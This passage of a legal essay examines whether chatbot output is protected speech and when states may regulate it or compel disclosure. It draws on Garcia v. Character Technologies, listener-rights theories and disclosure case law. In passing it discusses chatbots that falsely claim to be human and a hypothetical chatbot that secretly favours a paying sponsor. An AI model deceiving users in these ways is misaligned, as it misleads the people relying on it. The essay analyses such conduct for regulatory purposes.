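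Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, because the lawsuit sought to restrict what it could distribute to its users. She did not identify anything that hindered the users from speaking for themselves. The comparison with *Craig* also assumes that seller and customers want the same thing, as they did in that case, but this was less clear in *Garcia*. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* describes a brief that a University of Colorado law clinic filed for three youth organisations in support of the mother.

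To show that its users' rights were at stake, the company still had to show that the output was speech. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, Garcia argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intention to communicate a message. The company argued mostly by analogy, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and to people on social media.

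Conway wanted to know how the chatbots resembled these things. In *Brown* the Court had explained that video games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. She thought the company had not similarly explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She reasoned that speech must be expressive, and she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was expressive.

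Goldman finds this baffling because he considers stringing words together to be speech. He has a point about ordinary usage. Courts usually ask whether conduct, such as burning a flag or sleeping in a park, is expressive, and skip the question when a person has used words. But whether the First Amendment protects fluent text with no evident human author was a new question for the courts, and Conway left the company free to raise the argument again later with a better explanation.

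She let most of the lawsuit proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also allowed a claim that the company had misled users into believing its characters were real people. Both sides therefore relied on listeners, the company on their right to receive the output and the mother on their interest in knowing what they were talking to.

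### *Moody* and the missing human choice

Conway based her doubts about whether the output was speech on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media platforms remove, rank and label posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, as a newspaper does when it chooses opinion columns. The Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. Barthold acknowledges that the Court's discussion of curation was therefore not strictly necessary to the result. The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

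Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms and AI. She thought that if a platform's owners decide to exclude a view and write an algorithm that deletes posts expressing it, the algorithm simply carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

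Conway thought that Character.AI looked more like the AI tool. That may be right, but Barrett was asking about the platform's rights as a speaker. Character Technologies was relying on its users' rights as listeners, and Conway accepted that claim but then tested it with Barrett's question about speakers. A sentence isn't obviously less useful to its reader because no human chose it.

Barthold rejects Barrett's question altogether. He points to *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Court protected a parade's organisers even though they had let almost anyone march, and to Jackson Pollock, who didn't know where each drop of paint would land. In his view, an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets rules for its model, and those choices are enough for First Amendment protection.

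Barthold's best-known example is Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. After an outcry, Google paused the feature for pictures of people. Barthold takes the episode as proof that the public holds a company responsible for the views in its model's output. The episode does show that Google could steer the model. But Google presumably never set out to depict Black Nazis, so the episode also shows how little a company may know about a particular output before it appears.

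### Appeal, settlement and later cases

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). The judge and the appeals court can make an exception for an important and disputed legal question, and Character Technologies asked for one. FIRE filed a brief arguing that Conway's order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

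*The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the parties settled in January 2026. No appellate court has reviewed Conway's order, which doesn't bind other judges but may persuade them. On the arguments in front of her, she declined to decide whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output, though both sides sometimes describe her order as a ruling that it doesn't.

Several later suits against Character Technologies settled in the same month. By February 2026, a state court in San Francisco was coordinating about a dozen wrongful death and product liability cases against OpenAI. Those cases give judges another chance to address the question.

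In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had invented a story that he was an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host, a public figure, could not show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The Supreme Court created the actual malice rule under the First Amendment to protect publishers. The judge applied it to a chatbot's maker without deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech.

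Barrett's questions have influenced cases about social media. Barthold complains that two courts treated them as if they were conclusions: the federal appeals court for the western states, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), and a North Carolina court, in a case against TikTok.

### The case against protecting output

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, gives the most developed argument on the other side, ruling out each possible speaker in turn. A model has no constitutional rights, so its output can't be its own protected speech. A user who asks a question is not the author of the answer, any more than one person in a conversation is the author of the other's replies. The company has built a system that can express almost any opinion, including many that the company would reject, so the company is no more the speaker than a parent is when a child talks. Corporations derive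 their speech rights from the people who make them up, so if none of those people is speaking, neither is the corporation.

Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, wants legislatures to be able to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, for example. He fears that if courts treated every output as protected speech, they would strike down such laws.

Despite his paper's title, Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives AI output some protection. He would apply intermediate scrutiny when people use a model as a tool for their own writing. When they read what the model has written, he would protect their interest in listening, but only weakly. He bases this weaker protection on cases in which the audience had rights and the speaker did not. These include *Mandel*, the case of the Belgian Marxist whom American professors wanted to hear, and *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in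 which the Court upheld a California rule that kept journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. Salib concludes from these cases that the government needs only a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict pure listening.

*Mandel* is a serious problem for the companies' side because its structure closely matches that of the chatbot cases. Barthold leaves it off his list of precedents and calls it "a wash". Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI can raise serious First Amendment issues when they affect human listeners. In an earlier draft, which Salib quotes, he dismissed *Mandel* as an "exceedingly narrow" immigration case.

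Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case. The government wanted to deport Bridges, a foreign union organiser, over his alleged communist ties, and the Court treated what he had said and published as protected speech. Salib infers that the speakers' rights, not the immigration setting, explain why Bridges won and the professors lost. But Bridges already lived in the United States, while Mandel was asking to enter, and foreigners seeking entry have long had far weaker claims than residents facing deportation. The cases differ in both the speakers' rights and their immigration status, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

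*Pell* avoids that difficulty, but judges defer to prison officials almost as readily as to immigration officials. The California rule also didn't depend on what a prisoner wanted to say, and reporters could still write to prisoners.

Salib also has to explain *Lamont*, in which the readers of foreign propaganda won. In a footnote he describes it as a case about forcing dissidents to reveal themselves. Justice Douglas's worry that schoolteachers would be afraid to return the card required to receive the mail supports that reading. Justice Brennan's concurrence does not, and the Court cited it four years later, in *Stanley*, as authority for a right to receive ideas. On balance, the precedents seem to give listeners more protection than Salib allows, but less than Barthold claims.

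Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik go further than Salib. By his account, they argue that output only resembles its training data statistically and contains no ideas, so the First Amendment is irrelevant. Salib disagrees, because models can solve problems absent from their training data and because readers benefit from the output whether or not anything in the machine resembles a thought. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects that denying the output protection ignores human agency.

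### Could a state dictate what chatbots say about the government?

Suppose a state makes it illegal for a chatbot to criticise the governor. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* uses a similar example to show why users need protection. If freedom of speech covers the chatbot's output because of the people who read it, the ban restricts speech by viewpoint and courts will almost certainly strike it down.

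If free-speech protection does not cover a chatbot's output at all, a law regulating that output looks like a product rule, and the state needs only a conceivable reason for it, such as preventing misinformation. Barthold compares the result to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where officials keep replacing the history books. A government could rewrite a chatbot much faster, and its users might never notice.

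The state would still face some obstacles. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court explained that the government may ban libel, which is unprotected, but may not ban only the libel that criticises the government. It is uncertain whether this principle extends from unprotected speech to something a court has declared not to be speech. A law requiring chatbots to praise the governor would meet a different objection. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. A licence plate isn't normally the driver's speech, but the state had used it to make him carry a message. An AI company could make the same objection even if the rest of its chatbot's output were nobody's speech.

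One can also object to the law without identifying a speaker or a listener. In the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, one contributor prefers an approach that Kagan developed as a law professor, which focuses on the government's reasons for acting. A state that banned telescopes to stop people learning that the Earth goes round the Sun would be suppressing an idea, even though the stars are not speakers. The ban on criticising the governor has the same defect, whether a person or a chatbot writes the criticism.

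Salib's version of the theory would also rule out the governor's law fairly easily, because protecting a politician from criticism is not a legitimate purpose. It is harder to apply to a law that takes sides for a respectable reason. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to question official vaccine advice, on the ground that people who skip vaccines sometimes die. In *Mandel*, the government excluded advocates of one ideology, citing national security. If that case sets the general standard, the vaccine law might survive. But Salib suspects that *Mandel* may be exceptional on this point, and he thinks it especially pernicious for a government to promote political orthodoxy by distorting what people can hear.

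A government can influence some chatbots as a customer, without regulating anyone. In July 2025 President Trump required the language models that federal agencies use to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Barthold, who wants the strongest protection for AI output, thinks the order may be constitutional because the government is entitled to control its own speech. He would object if the order applied to everyone else's models.

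If free-speech law didn't cover chatbot output at all, the state could dictate what chatbots say. This risk is a strong reason to cover output, but a weaker reason to give every output full protection. A court could forbid the state to favour viewpoints and still review other rules about chatbots more leniently, such as a law that makes a chatbot identify itself as software.

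## The case for regulating speech on listeners' behalf, and the case against

If courts protect chatbot output for the sake of the people who read it, those people's interests might also justify regulating it. Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has made this argument since 2016. She and her co-authors began with "strong AI", meaning hypothetical machines that can actually think. In *Siri-ously?*, Massaro and Norton (2016) found grounds in free speech theory both for protecting such machines' speech and for regulating it, in each case to serve human listeners. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski (2017) developed the idea further in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*. In 2018 Norton applied it to existing software, such as propaganda bots.

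Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment covers machine speech because that speech is valuable to human listeners.
2. Some machine speech harms listeners by deceiving them, coercing them or discriminating against them.
3. Courts already let the government restrict or compel some speech to protect listeners, for example in advertising.
4. The government may therefore regulate machine speech to protect listeners from these harms.
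5. Listeners use the source of a message to judge how good and how credible it is.
6. The government may therefore require truthful disclosure that a message comes from a machine.

Norton's evidence of harm is mostly about how easy it has become to produce and spread speech. She cites the legal scholar Tim Wu, who points out that attention is now scarcer than speech, so a government or a troll can bury a message under distractions instead of banning it. Bots make this even easier. Norton says that markets, social norms or better design may sometimes protect listeners instead of law.

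She also argues that speakers who hide where a message comes from usually benefit at their listeners' expense. Her main exception is the whistleblower who reasonably fears retaliation, because the public would lose valuable information if whistleblowers had to give their names.

The argument is weakest where it uses a reason for protecting speech to justify a power to regulate it. Many people support free speech mainly because they don't trust the government to decide what others should hear. Norton replies that theories based on this distrust also exist to protect listeners. But they protect listeners from officials, so they can hardly support a rule that lets officials decide which messages are bad for people. A duty to disclose that software wrote a message is less vulnerable to this objection, because an official can enforce it by finding out what wrote the message, without judging whether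 the message was bad for people.

Salib (2024) wouldn't need most of these steps. In his view, readers have only a weak right to receive AI output, so a state with a genuine and legitimate reason could presumably require a disclosure.

### When the speaker knows more

Norton (2019), in *Powerful Speakers and Their Listeners*, notes that the law already sometimes puts listeners first outside public discourse, when they have less information or less power than the speaker. The government may then forbid the speaker to lie, require truthful disclosures or prohibit coercion. She would extend this approach from commerce and the professions to employers addressing their workers, and to organizations that offer services to women seeking reproductive health care.

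Norton's most developed example is employers. In *Truth and Lies in the Workplace*, Norton (2016) argues that employers who mislead workers about their legal rights, or fail to mention those rights, can distort important decisions in their workers' lives. Estlund (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Power at Work*, adds that labor law depends almost entirely on workers to assert their own rights, though many don't know what those rights are. A worker who believes a false statement about overtime pay may never claim the pay they are owed. Estlund is persuaded by Norton's argument that courts should consider relative power when they review speech restrictions and compelled disclosures.

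The man buying a used car is in a somewhat similar position. The dealer knows that Megan is software and may know which appeals worked on earlier customers. Georgetown Law's *Technology, Listeners, and the First Amendment* points out that companies that collect data about people can also tailor messages to shape their responses. But the dealer has much less power over him than an employer would, because he can close the chat and buy a warranty elsewhere or not at all. Norton's account therefore gives the state a better reason to tell him that Megan is software than to shield him from the sales pitch.

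It is less useful for regulating a campaign chatbot, because an election is public discourse, even if the campaign knows a great deal about each voter. The Supreme Court has also moved away from one of Norton's models. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices, and it declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. *Chiles*, the case about a counselor's conversations with her clients, makes it even harder to use professional regulation as a model for AI regulation.

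### The trouble with starting from the speaker

A theory that free speech exists chiefly for speakers can't easily explain why requiring a notice should be easier to justify than banning the sales pitch. Under that theory, the customer's ignorance is only a harm to weigh against the dealer's choice of what to say.

Some speaker-centred theories do allow the notice. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker thought that the First Amendment shouldn't protect advertising, because the market determines what advertisers say, rather than anyone's own values. On that view, the state could make the dealer identify Megan as software, but it could also have kept Virginia's pharmacists from advertising their prices, which would have left customers worse informed. A theory that starts with listeners can allow the first law and reject the second.

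### Matching speakers with listeners

Norton writes mostly about what is good for listeners, while James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, writes about what they choose. His *Listeners' Choices* (2019) treats speech as a matching problem, like assigning medical students to hospitals. If each of *n* listeners attends to one of *m* speakers, there are *m* to the power *n* possible arrangements. Two listeners and three speakers have nine, and a billion of each have a number written as a one followed by nine billion zeros.

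Some arrangement of who listens to whom will come about whatever the law does, so the question is whose choices should shape it. Grimmelmann favors listeners' choices because a person can follow only one or a few speeches at a time, while a speech can reach any number of people.

He works through several versions of a speech criticizing a mayor:

- When a willing speaker addresses a willing listener, the police interfere with free speech if they arrest either person. They also interfere if they leave both alone and drown out the speech with air horns.
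- If one person nearby wants to hear the speech and another doesn't, the willing listener wins, because silencing the speaker would break up a willing pair.
- If two speakers compete for one person, that person's choice decides between them.
- If a speaker addresses a single person who doesn't want to listen, free speech principles don't settle the matter, though Grimmelmann would generally side with the listener.

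The argument for regulation depends heavily on how easily willing listeners can be separated from unwilling ones. In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on showing films with nudity at drive-in cinemas whose screens were visible from the street. A wall big enough to hide the cinema's screen might have cost $250,000, whereas passersby could simply look away. Separating listeners is easier with mail, because a sender can skip one address and still reach the others. It is easier still with chatbots, because a company can change one user's settings without affecting anyone else.

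Listeners also choose with less information than speakers, who know what they are about to say. A listener can't fully judge a message until he has heard it, and by then he has already given it his attention. *Listeners' Choices Online* (Grimmelmann, 2025) describes several laws that reduce this disadvantage. Commercial emailers may not use misleading headers, callers may not fake their caller ID to defraud people, and faxed advertisements must identify the sender. A notice that Megan is software would serve much the same purpose by helping the customer decide whether to keep reading.

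*Listeners' Choices Online* also covers search engines and recommendation feeds, which help people choose among other people's speech. Grimmelmann thinks the state should mostly leave their rankings alone, because there is no neutral way to rank results and an official who changed the ranking would interfere with users' choices. But he would let the state act against a disloyal search engine, meaning one that shows users results other than those it predicts they will find most relevant. Officials would only have to compare what the search engine displayed with what its own system had predicted the user would want, without deciding which results were best.

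### A chatbot that takes an advertiser's money

Suppose the car buyer leaves Megan and asks a general-purpose chatbot to recommend a warranty. Based on what he has told it, the chatbot would normally rank one company's warranty first and another's third. But the third-ranked company pays for placement, so the chatbot recommends its warranty without mentioning the payment.

This looks disloyal in Grimmelmann's sense. He would also let the state require selection services to disclose substantial financial ties to the speakers they recommend, since people reasonably expect to know when someone has a financial reason to tell them one thing rather than another. But *Listeners' Choices Online* covers services that carry or recommend other people's speech and sets aside speech an intermediary produces itself. A chatbot both chooses a product and writes the recommendation, so his theory applies to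 it only by analogy.

The state may also find it hard to establish what the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsorship. If the company added a hidden instruction to favor the sponsor, an investigator could run the model with and without that instruction and compare the answers. If the company trained the model to prefer the sponsor, there may be no unsponsored ranking to compare against. The state would then need other evidence of disloyalty, such as internal documents or the company's promises to users.

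A ban on paid placement would be harder to defend than a duty to disclose it. Alan Chen, responding to Grimmelmann in *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online*, notes that social media platforms depend on advertising and argues that the state surely can't stop them from giving it priority. Disclosure leaves the advertisement in place and lets users know that the placement is paid.

The loyalty rule wouldn't apply to Megan, because a dealer's sales agent, human or not, has no duty to recommend a rival's warranty to customers. Megan would be disloyal only if posing as an independent adviser.

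### Keeping people in the dark for their own good

Rhode Island once banned advertising liquor prices anywhere except inside the shops, hoping to keep prices higher so that people would drink less. One store ran an advertisement that listed low prices for peanuts and crisps and put the word "WOW" next to pictures of rum and vodka. The state fined it $400 because the advertisement implied that the liquor was cheap too. In *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down the ban. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts should be especially skeptical of laws that "keep people in the dark" for what the government thinks is their own good.

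The Court went further in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). Congress had let pharmacists mix customized drugs without the usual federal approval, provided they didn't advertise particular drugs. Five justices held the advertising restriction unconstitutional. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected the idea that the government may suppress truthful commercial information to stop people from making bad decisions with it.

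Barthold makes the same objection to AI regulation in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, where he says that attempts to restrict access to AI output assume that "citizens cannot be trusted to think for themselves". He is right about many possible laws. For example, a ban on Megan's reminder that cars break down would hide a true and relevant fact from adults because they might act on it.

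But both decisions suggest that governments may still require disclosures. In a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that a state has good reason to require sellers to give consumers useful information or to protect people from misleading or aggressive sales practices, and that courts should review such laws less strictly. O'Connor suggested that the government could require a label saying that nobody had tested the customized drug for federal approval.

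Calling a notice a disclosure doesn't settle whether it is paternalistic. A state could write one meant to frighten people away from chatbots, such as a warning that they "may be trying to control you". That would be closer to the paternalism the Court rejected than to a plain statement that Megan is an AI.

### Listeners who want different things

Norton admits that listeners' interests often conflict. Trolls, for example, enjoy abusive posts partly because other people find the posts unpleasant. If the state regulates speech on listeners' behalf, somebody has to decide which listeners' interests to protect.

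Grimmelmann uses a dispute over a radio station's format to show how poorly officials can represent actual listeners when everyone shares a few channels. In 1972 the Federal Communications Commission let a station near Toledo, Ohio, replace its progressive rock with "generally middle of the road music". The Citizens Committee to Keep Progressive Rock objected, and a federal appeals court ordered a hearing on whether the area had enough progressive rock. The judges had to consider whether "golden oldies" were different from "middle of the road". The commission later stopped reviewing stations' formats.

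Chatbot users will disagree too. One person wants to know immediately whether he is talking to software, while another is in the middle of a fantasy story with a companion chatbot and doesn't want reminders. Because each has a separate conversation, the state doesn't have to choose between them the way the commission had to choose one format for a whole city. It could require a notice at the start and let adults turn off later reminders.

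The first notice that a speaker is software should probably be given by default, because people who don't know this have no reason to ask. Once told, they can ask not to be reminded. Someone who would rather not have known does lose something, since they can't forget the notice at will. That loss seems small next to the risk of misleading people who would want to know, though it would grow if a state required a reminder every few messages.

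### The quiet heckler's veto

Lawyers speak of a heckler's veto when the authorities silence a speaker because a hostile crowd objects. Chen fears that too much respect for listeners' choices could act as a "quiet heckler's veto". People would filter out whatever they disliked, and speakers such as opponents of abortion or protesters against the war in Gaza would lose the chance to persuade people who disagree with them.

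Chen imagines a platform called Balanced Social Media. It flags doubtful claims, and it might show users an opposing view after ten stories in a row from their own side. The platform explains these features when users join, but users can't turn them off. Chen argues that Grimmelmann's loyalty rule might let lawmakers forbid these features, because the platform deliberately shows people things they don't want to see. Grimmelmann could answer that a platform that discloses its methods isn't dishonest. Chen replies that most people would never read the disclosure, and cites a survey in which 91 percent of people accepted terms of service without reading them.

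The same problem could arise with chatbots. If loyalty means giving users what they want to hear, a regulator might penalize a chatbot for correcting a user's mistake. A better rule would require it to give its honest best answer, even an unwelcome one. Grimmelmann's test refers to what users will find relevant, which permits this rule but doesn't require it. He concedes that the dispute over echo chambers is partly about whether society should serve individual choices or collective needs, and that a theory built on listeners' choices can't resolve it.

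Chen's worry is a much weaker objection to a one-time notice. A voter who learns that a campaign's canvasser is software may stop reading at once, and the campaign loses its chance to persuade him, but residents have always been able to turn canvassers away. The state would be interfering with persuasion if it assumed that every voter wanted to do so.

### Speakers who have claims of their own

In a 2018 essay, Norton asks what follows if free speech law is "listeners all the way down". In *Are Speech Rights for Speakers?* (2017), Leslie Kendrick accepts that courts have designed many free speech rules with listeners in mind, but argues that a right of free speech must also give weight to speakers' own interests.

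Suppose a town has heard every possible complaint about its mayor, and a resident stands up to repeat one. The city shouldn't be able to silence him, even if the audience learns nothing. Grimmelmann's theory also offers little protection to someone who speaks alone in a forest, since it treats communication between two willing people as the central case. Grimmelmann accepts that other theories might protect that person.

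Norton can give up the claim that free speech is only about listeners and keep most of her argument about machines. People can have rights as speakers while a chatbot's output is protected because of its readers' rights. This distinction is harder to apply when a person uses a chatbot to express his own views. If an activist writes an argument about abortion and has software adapt it for each reader, a compelled notice interrupts a human speaker. The state may still be able to require the notice, but it can't justify it merely by pointing out that software has no views of its own.

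The dealer's claim is weaker than the activist's, because the law protects commercial speech largely for its value to customers. But Norton's argument doesn't eliminate the dealer's claim.

### Companies and the language of listeners

Commercial speech gained protection in *Virginia Pharmacy* because consumers wanted to know drug prices. Alan Morrison, who argued the case for them, later wrote that he had hoped courts would keep weighing how useful information was to consumers, and complained that they mostly asked whether it was true. Norton quotes him along with two other critics of the change.

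One of these critics, Morgan Weiland, argues that courts have changed what they mean by listeners. An older tradition treated listeners as a public that needed information to govern itself. More recent decisions treat them as individual shoppers and voters and, in her view, subordinate their rights to those of corporations. She thinks companies always benefit from the resulting deregulation, but that it is unclear whether listeners do.

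The other critic, Tamara Piety, calls the change a "bait-and-switch" and says that *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) completed it. Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records that showed which medicines each doctor prescribed. Drug salespeople used the records to tailor their pitches, which the law still allowed if the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that a state may not burden speech because it "finds expression too persuasive", and noted that doctors could decline to meet the salespeople. A dealer whose software tailors its pitch to a new father would cite that decision.

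*The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) proposes that courts return to the original reason for protecting commercial speech, the interests of human consumers and listeners. Courts would stop relying on the interests of nonhuman speakers or the value of information for its own sake. They would also distinguish more sharply between corporations and people. This would help a state defend a notice about Megan, because the dealer could no longer use consumers' interests to win protection and then ignore them when the state regulated him.

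The history that critics recount gives states a reason to be wary of Norton's first step. If courts protect AI output for users' sake, companies may keep that protection even when it no longer serves users. Norton hopes that disputes over machines will push courts back toward listeners' interests, but *Sorrell* offers little support for that hope. Still, the history doesn't show that listener arguments are wrong or that companies always misuse them. Liquor shoppers in Rhode Island, for example, gained when shops could advertise their prices.

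This neglect extends beyond commerce. *Fear and Free Speech* criticizes the Supreme Court's decision in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which defined the threats that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. People who receive threats often stop going out or posting online, so they lose speech too, but the Court didn't acknowledge that loss.

### Lies about who is speaking

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez introduced himself at a California water board meeting as a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law, six to three.

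This is a problem for a theory based on listeners' interests. Everyone at the meeting had an interest in the truth, and none of them benefited from the lie. But Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, would not let the government punish a statement merely because it was false. He feared that this would let the government police lies on any subject. He also thought that the public could correct this lie, for example by checking a database of medal winners. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a less demanding test but agreed that the law reached too many harmless lies.

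A state therefore can't assume it may punish every false claim by a chatbot to be human. It would have a good case against a sales chatbot, because Kennedy accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable things. Congress rewrote the medals law in 2013 to cover people who lie to gain money, property or some other tangible benefit. The state would have a harder case against a chatbot that claims to be human while discussing religion and sells nothing.

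The state could reply that a lie told in a private chat is harder for other people to correct. Alvarez lied in public, where reporters and veterans could expose him. Nobody else reads the messages that Megan sends to one customer, and he can't look Megan up in a database. A notice supplies the correction that other people would otherwise have to provide. The state could also point out that *Alvarez* concerned a criminal penalty for a false statement, whereas a disclosure law makes the speaker add a true one. But the decision doesn't directly support compelling speech, and companies can fairly say that it shows how reluctant the Court is to let officials supervise the truth.

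### How much of Norton's argument survives

A narrower version of Norton's first step is sound. Readers' interests are a good reason to protect AI output that no human wrote, though the Supreme Court hasn't yet applied that reasoning to chatbots. But readers' interests aren't the only reason to protect speech, and people who use AI to express themselves still have their own claims to protection.

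Her general conclusion, that the government may regulate machine speech to protect listeners from harm, is too broad. It holds for fraud and some forms of coercion, but not when the only harm is that a truthful message persuaded someone. The decisions on liquor prices and drug marketing make regulation on that ground very hard to defend. Manipulation may be a separate ground for regulation.

The disclosure proposal is the easiest to defend, because it gives people information and lets them decide what to do with it. The case for it is strongest when a company uses software to sell something to a person who doesn't know they are dealing with software. It is weaker in politics, where speakers may have good reasons to hide their identities and where Norton's account of unequal power doesn't apply. People can also ignore a notice or tire of it, and some will give it more weight than it deserves,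 so Norton goes too far when she suggests that more information about a message's source is nearly always better for listeners.

Even in the used car case, her argument shows only that the state has a legitimate reason to require a notice. The dealer can still challenge the notice's wording, size and frequency, and a court would probably judge those under the *Zauderer* test.

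## The tests for laws that make a company disclose

The dealer who uses Megan would want a judge to apply almost any test except *Zauderer*. Most disclosure laws survive that test, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, while few survive strict scrutiny. The dealer would argue that *Zauderer* is an exception and that he is protected by the general rule that the government may not tell people what to say.

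### Why forced speech is suspect

In 1942 West Virginia required schoolchildren to salute the American flag, and schools expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused because they considered it idolatry. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion or make citizens profess their faith in it. He suggested that the government needs an even more urgent reason to force a statement than to force silence. The salute rule required these children to publicly deny beliefs that they could have kept to themselves if the state had only silenced them.

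The Court followed *Barnette* in *Wooley v. Maynard*, the case about New Hampshire's license plates, where it described speaking and declining to speak as two parts of "individual freedom of mind". This reasoning gives a car dealer little basis for objecting to a law that makes his software say "I am an AI", because the disclosure doesn't require him to profess a belief he rejects.

A case about charities would help him more. North Carolina learned in the 1980s that its largest professional fundraisers had kept well over half the money they collected. The state then made paid fundraisers tell potential donors, before asking for anything, what average share of their collections over the past year had gone to charities. Seven justices held this requirement unconstitutional in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina, Inc.* (1988).

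The state argued that it was compelling only a statement of fact. Justice William Brennan replied that compelled statements of fact burden speech too. He imagined a law requiring anyone who supported a government project to begin every speech with the average cost overruns on similar projects. The figures might be accurate and relevant, but the speaker would have to begin with evidence against his own position. Fundraisers also faced a practical burden, because a donor who disliked the percentage would hang up before hearing an explanation.

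North Carolina also argued that the percentage concerned the fundraiser's profit and was therefore commercial speech. Brennan was willing to assume so, but he would not divide the fundraiser's appeal into parts and apply a different test to each. When commercial speech is "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech, a court applies the stricter test to both.

### What the state must prove under strict scrutiny

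The Court called its test in *Riley* "exacting", but it has since cited the case as an example of strict scrutiny. "Exacting scrutiny" now usually means the separate test for election and donor disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, a judge presumes the law is invalid. The state must prove both that its interest is compelling and that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

North Carolina failed largely because it had other options. It could have published the fundraisers' figures itself, and it could have prosecuted fundraisers who lied. Donors could also ask how much of their money would reach the charity, and another state law required fundraisers to answer.

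However, Brennan wrote in a footnote that a state could make fundraisers "disclose unambiguously" that they were professionals. This footnote is probably the best authority for a bot disclosure law outside commerce. "I am paid to ask you for money" and "I am an AI" are both short facts about the speaker that a listener may want to know to judge the rest of the conversation.

The footnote is not binding authority, because nobody had challenged a rule of that kind. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to join it. He thought donors already expected fundraisers to be paid, so a fundraiser who didn't mention it misled almost nobody. He believed a state may punish particular deceptions but may not make everyone disclose in advance. He would rather trust listeners to find things out for themselves than trust the government to decide what they should be told.

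### *Central Hudson* and the electricity ban

During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. It decided to keep the ban after the shortage eased, in order to conserve energy. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). Justice Lewis Powell set out four questions for judges to ask about a restriction on commercial speech:

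1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the First Amendment doesn't protect it.
2. Does the state have a substantial interest?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The state has to justify the restriction. New York met the second and third requirements easily, because energy conservation was plainly important and the utility was unlikely to have fought the ban unless it thought advertising increased electricity sales. New York lost on the fourth because its ban covered advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might have saved energy, and the commission hadn't shown that a milder rule would fail. Powell suggested that the commission could have tried a compelled disclosure instead, requiring advertisements to state how efficient and expensive the service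 was.

New York also claimed that the ban would keep electricity rates fair. Powell accepted that interest as substantial but found the connection between advertising and fair rates too speculative.

Two later decisions clarified the test. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court explained that a rule must reasonably fit its purpose but need not be the least restrictive one possible. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it required the state to show that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it.

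### *Zauderer* and the customer's need for facts

In 1982, Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and gained 106 clients. He promised that clients who lost would owe no "legal fees", but did not mention that they might have to pay court costs. Ohio reprimanded him for the omission, for including a drawing of the device and for giving legal advice in an advertisement.

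In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Zauderer on the drawing and the advice, but upheld the reprimand for the omission. Justice Byron White doubted that ordinary readers knew the difference between "fees" and "costs". He wrote that the danger of deception was so obvious that Ohio didn't need a survey to prove it.

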